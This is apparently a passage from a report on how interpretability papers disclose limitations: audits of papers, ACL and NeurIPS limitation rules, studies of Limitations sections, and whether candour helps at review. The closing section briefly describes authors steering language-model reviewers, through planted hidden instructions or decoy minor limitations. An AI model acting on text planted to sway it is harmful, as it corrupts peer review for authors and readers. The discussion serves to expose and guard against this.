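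The example is clear, but it treats Wang and colleagues unfairly. Lin and Liu criticize them for never engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but Lin and Liu themselves date that work to a year after the circuit paper. Nanda also cites the circuit paper as an existence proof of self-repair, in which other parts of a model take over when a researcher disables the ones that normally do a job, so Wang and colleagues had already encountered a form of the parallel-pathway problem. Lin and Liu also write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the direction they patched was the only source of the effect, when that paper's main point was that this assumption can fail.

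Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers, deliberately selected from several branches of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two separated the two, but both were mainly critiques of methods. One person coded all ten papers.

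A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections. It counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements were resolved. But the two coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as title, venue and year. They could not have found a section in the body of a paper, so the audit is not evidence that such sections are missing. Lin and Liu disclose this restriction in the main text but leave it out when they report the result in their abstract.

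The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They agreed on 57% of papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to recognise. But coders would also disagree if the coding rules were vague or the abstracts too short to judge. The ten-paper audit shows that prominent papers leave these sections out, but neither audit can establish how common the omission is.

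One objection is that authors would fill the new sections with boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that guidance for reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist, and they provide templates for each method. But the templates could make boilerplate easier to write, since authors can copy a list of assumptions without thinking. The fourth step protects best against this, at least when authors choose to run a test, because they can't copy the result from a template.

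### Where each limitation belongs

A limitation that would change a reader's main conclusion belongs in the abstract. Nanda suggests using the abstract's last sentences to state the standard of evidence, for example by calling the work a preliminary step. Captions should explain how to interpret a figure, so a caption for transcripts is a good place to say how the author chose them. The discussion can cover the main limitations and what follows from them. Technical detail and long lists can go in an appendix, but few people will read it, so nothing essential should appear only there.

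In the abstract, Lindsey clearly warns that introspection in current models is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He could have added in a few words that even the best success rate was only about 20%. That figure comes later, so someone who reads only the abstract won't see it.

Some readers never open the paper. According to METR (2025), many people thought its earlier study of the length of tasks that AI can complete covered all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The earlier paper discussed this limitation at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. METR expected people to share the main graph from its developer trial without the paper, so it put as much context as it could into the graph's title and subtitle. Anthropic stated in its public summary of the attribution-graph work that the method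 captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

### Understating results

Authors can also mislead readers by claiming too little. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned that language technology researchers who play down their field's successes, often in reaction to hype, damage their credibility and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

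METR considered titling the main graph of its developer trial "Developers Overestimate Speedup", without mentioning the slowdown. The evidence for the overestimate was stronger, and that finding seemed more likely to hold in other settings. But many METR researchers already believed that AI was advancing quickly, and the slowdown was in some tension with their earlier results. If they were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have hidden evidence of their mistake. METR kept the slowdown in the title because it was a real, measured effect.

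The same applies to a rival explanation that the author has tested and ruled out. If the medical unit responds to plainly worded medical advice but not to botanical Latin, the author should say that the Latin explanation failed. Writing only that the unit "may be related to medicine" would leave readers wondering whether it detects Latin instead.

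## What authors disclose in practice, and what it does for publication

The main conferences in natural language processing (NLP) now require authors to write about limitations. EMNLP made a Limitations section compulsory in 2022, and ACL did the same in 2023. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that the ACL conferences share, followed with its December 2023 cycle. Interpretability is one of the service's topic areas, so the rule covers much of the work this report discusses.

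### What the rules require

The ACL rule requires a limitations section at the end of the paper. The organisers reject any paper without one before it reaches reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. The section can be any length and doesn't count towards the page limit, but authors may not use it to introduce new methods, analyses or results. An experiment that rules out a rival explanation therefore has to fit into the main paper, which is limited to eight pages, or four for a short paper.

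NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, uses a checklist instead. NeurIPS (2021) developed it with dozens of researchers and took some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses its limitations, and authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify their answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS advises them to state strong assumptions, consider what would follow if those assumptions failed, and reflect on the scope of their claims. Lin and Liu want something similar for causal claims. But neither the checklist item nor the *Distill* worksheet covers rival explanations.

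| | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Limitations section | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Grounds for desk rejection | No Limitations section | No checklist |
| Space | Outside the page limit | Within the nine pages of the main text |

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both try to reassure authors who fear that admitting limitations will get their paper rejected. NeurIPS promises in its checklist to instruct reviewers "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations", and ACL Rolling Review repeats the promise in its own checklist. In its reviewer handbook, NeurIPS (2026) goes further, saying that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being upfront. The review form includes a question about limitations, and NeurIPS counts honesty about a paper's weaknesses towards the paper's quality score.

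Under these instructions, reviewers shouldn't penalize authors for disclosing a flaw, but they can still penalize the flaw itself. The same handbook gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. A reviewer who reads that the authors tested only one model can give them credit for saying so and still lower the paper's score for it. If that happens, the authors can't tell whether the reviewer would have noticed the flaw if they hadn't disclosed it.

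The 2026 *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability for papers of up to six pages that try to reproduce established interpretability results. A failed reproduction can expose a limitation that the original authors didn't know about, and so couldn't have disclosed under any rule.

### Six years of Limitations sections

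The ACL rules have produced thousands of Limitations sections. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 of them from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. One language model split each section into short units, and a second assigned each unit one or more codes, such as "scope limitation" or "future work". The second model could propose new codes, which the researchers reviewed before adding any. The researchers began with 18 kinds of limitation and finished with 40.

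To check the model's labels, two or three of the researchers labelled the sections of 150 papers by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model scored 0.80 against their labels on F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. Agreement among the researchers was 0.644, where 1 is perfect, and adding the model as another labeller barely changed it (0.647), so the model was about as consistent as the people were. Its labels are good enough to follow broad trends, though any single one could easily be wrong.

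The mandate worked in the narrow sense that authors complied. Fewer than 10% of papers had a Limitations section before the mandate, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and all papers at EMNLP 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted under the mandate lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere.

Authors also began to name more kinds of limitation. The average per section rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, while the median section length under the mandate stayed between 138 and 150 words. Covering more limitations in about the same space needn't make a section worse. The specific example about the medical unit earlier in this reference covers its scope, its failure rate and an untested rival explanation in 60 words. But authors who name three limitations in 140 words and also praise the method have little room to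 explain how much each limitation matters.

The timing of the increase in variety doesn't fit very well with the mandate as its cause. ACL's average had already reached 2.44 in 2021, when the section was still voluntary. Between 2023 and 2025, when nearly every paper complied, ACL's average started and ended at 2.89, and EMNLP's rose only from 2.89 to 3.02. The early figures are also shaky. Subtracting the papers published under the mandate leaves only about 220 to 260 earlier sections, all by authors who volunteered to write one, so comparing them with later sections partly compares volunteers with everyone else.

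The same problem affects the most striking trend in the data. Limitations of scope, such as having tested only certain models or languages, appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and over 65% in 2025. Limitations of the method itself became less common after 2021, and scope limitations overtook them almost exactly when the mandate arrived. Perhaps authors who had to write something chose the limitation that is easiest to find, because every study leaves some model or language untested. But large language models spread through the field in the same years, and the fastest-growing kind of scope limitation was that the results might not hold for larger models. Thaeprasit and colleagues mention this explanation and do not claim that the mandate caused the shift.

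They also report that authors disclose similar limitations across research areas, since only 32 of 1,160 combinations of area and limitation differed significantly from the average. But the test could easily have missed real differences, because it used a very strict threshold to allow for so many comparisons, and many combinations must have been rare. Interpretability was one of the areas that did differ, with authors mentioning gaps in theory 2.8 times as often as expected and a lack of interpretability in their own work 3.3 times as often.

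### Limitations that turn into something else

Authors often follow a limitation with a remark that makes it sound less serious. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 40.2% of the remarks directly after a limitation, excluding further limitations, were about future work. The rate expected by chance was 32.8%, which they estimated by shuffling the order of the remarks within each paper 2,000 times. They call this pattern a "Soft Landing". Claims of strong performance were also more common than chance just before a limitation, at 17.5% of such remarks against 11.8%.

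The order alone is weak evidence of motive, as Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge. Academic writers conventionally put future work last, which would produce some of the pattern even if nobody was trying to soften anything. A remark about future work can also be useful if it specifies the experiment that would settle the question.

Replacing the limitation with future work is harder to excuse. In 2025, 90 papers, or 1.4%, had a Limitations section in which the model found no stated limitation. When the researchers read these sections, they found some that only proposed extending the work. The researcher with the medical unit might write that "testing the unit in French is an exciting direction", which is true but doesn't tell the reader that the results cover only English. Such a paper complies with the rule and would pass a desk check for the heading.

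All these figures describe what authors said, so they can't show whether the stated limitations were true or whether the authors left out worse ones. Comparing a paper with its reviews can help investigate omissions. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this comparison that includes the reviews of 2,802 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022. A language model extracted an average of eight limitations from each paper and ten from its reviews.

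The two averages don't mean that authors omitted two limitations each, because several reviewers contributed to the ten, the model's way of dividing up the text affects both counts, and reviewers can be wrong. The more important number is how many of the reviewers' serious points the authors had already made. Al Azher and colleagues argue that authors underreport limitations and give generic ones when a venue requires them, but they base this on earlier work, much of it in medicine. They cite John Ioannidis's 2007 finding that only 17% of articles in leading journals mentioned limitations, and 1% did so in the abstract.

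### Whether candour costs acceptances

The checklists give authors a practical reason to disclose limitations as well as a promise. NeurIPS warns that a limitation hurts authors more if reviewers discover it than if the paper acknowledges it. This is probably true of flaws that reviewers are likely to find. But suppose, for illustration, that a flaw hurts a paper's chances twice as much when reviewers discover it as when the author discloses it. An author who cares only about acceptance then does better by staying silent whenever reviewers have less than an even chance of finding the flaw, so the argument fails for flaws that only the author knows about.

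Researchers with long experience of peer review don't agree on a simple account of what it rewards. Nanda is unsure whether acknowledging limitations helps or hurts. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he writes that reviewers favour work that feels novel and shiny, but dislike work that feels too new or challenges what they believe. As support, he cites a NeurIPS 2021 experiment that gave some papers two separate sets of reviewers and compared their decisions. That experiment can show that reviewing is inconsistent, but two committees can disagree without either preferring novelty.

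By contrast, Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, thinks that marginal and boring papers get in more easily than truly interesting ones (*How to win a best paper award*, 2026). Most of Carlini's award-winning papers were rejected at least once, and one was rejected four times. The two views are compatible if reviewers want a paper to be new but not too new. In that case, stating a limitation could help a paper by making a bold claim easier to believe, or hurt it by narrowing a modest claim until too little is left to publish.

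Negative results face a similar obstacle. NeurIPS now lets authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but the guidelines set a high bar for significance and originality. The result must be surprising, and the authors must explain it with deeper analysis. A finding that the medical unit responds to Latin words after all would probably not qualify unless many people had believed the original claim, but it is still worth a paragraph in a paper about something else.

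Nanda advises the people he mentors to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, and to think about what reviewers like only near the end, while writing and submitting. If catering to reviewers makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo those changes before posting it on arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers share their papers. He recognises that conferences matter less for him than for someone who still needs a first publication.

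This is sensible for emphasis and style but risky for limitations. If authors cut a serious limitation before review and restore it afterwards, the reviewers have judged a stronger claim than the authors believe. The conference version also remains in the proceedings, where some readers will find it first. Authors have better ways to save space. ACL venues don't count the limitations section towards the page limit, and NeurIPS gives accepted papers an extra page, where authors can expand a limitation they stated briefly in the submission.

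Carlini also tells authors not to hedge the abstract and to state "the clean (but true) version" of the result. This advice is largely compatible with putting limitations in the abstract, because an author can narrow a claim instead of hedging it. For example, a claim that covers only English exam questions can be clean and true without hedging. Elsewhere Carlini recommends running the experiment that answers a sceptical reader's question before the reader can ask it. The author can then report a result instead of a limitation.

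### Whether candour earns trust

Nanda thinks more highly of papers that admit their limitations, and research on persuasion gives some support to the idea that most readers do too. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of one-sided and two-sided messages found that, on average, a message that raises an objection and answers it persuades people more than one that ignores the objection, but a message that raises an objection and leaves it unanswered tends to persuade them less.

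If the same holds for papers, it matters a great deal what follows the limitation. An author who writes that the unit might respond to Latin words, and then reports that it ignored botanical Latin, has answered the objection. One who writes that future work should look into Latin words has only raised it. In the sections that Thaeprasit and colleagues studied, 8.2% of the remarks directly after a limitation described something the authors had done about it, about a fifth as many as the remarks about future work. (Some authors will have described their efforts elsewhere in the paper.)

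Disclosing limitations can also make readers trust the researchers more. In an experiment Jakob Jensen published in 2008, people who read news reports about cancer research found the scientists more trustworthy when a report included the study's limitations and attributed them to the scientists themselves. A reader may be less convinced by the result but more inclined to believe its author next time, which is the right outcome for an honest author with an uncertain result.

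Reviewers differ from both groups because they have expertise, look for weaknesses, and have to give a score. To measure how stated limitations affect them, someone would need to send comparable reviewers the same paper with and without those limitations, and ideally a third version in which the authors had tested the most serious limitation. Comparing the scores of published papers wouldn't isolate this effect, because careful authors probably disclose more and also do better research.

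### When the reviewer is a language model

Some reviewers now use a language model to write part or all of their reviews. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text on the submissions and reviews at the workshop they chaired. It classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. In 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of the reviews in full. The detector measures only style, so its results don't show whether a model came up with a reviewer's criticisms or only polished them.

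Language-model reviewers could change what disclosure does for an author. In 2024, Ye and colleagues reported in *Are We There Yet?* that these reviewers repeated authors' disclosed limitations much more than human reviewers did. They warned that authors could exploit this by disclosing minor problems, which the model would then repeat in place of more serious ones. An honest author worries instead that the model will turn a careful Limitations section into a list of reasons to reject the paper.

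Arditi and colleagues did not look at stated limitations, so the workshop data can't show which of these happens more. They did compare reviews of 24 papers that the detector classed as heavily AI-written, each with at least one review that read as human and one that read as AI-written. The reviews that read as AI-written gave recommendations 1.38 points higher on average. The model may have scored the papers more generously than a person would, but people who hand over their reviewing may also be less demanding to begin with, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

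For 2026, NeurIPS planned a randomised experiment in which every reviewer could use an approved language model for some papers but not for others. The handbook forbids authors to plant hidden instructions for a model, but it also describes "a gray zone" in which authors adjust their text so that a model will review it favourably. A list of harmless limitations could fall into that zone, since every item might be true. Authors can avoid giving that impression by starting with the limitation that would most weaken their main claim, so that even a reviewer who copies only the first limitation includes the most important one.
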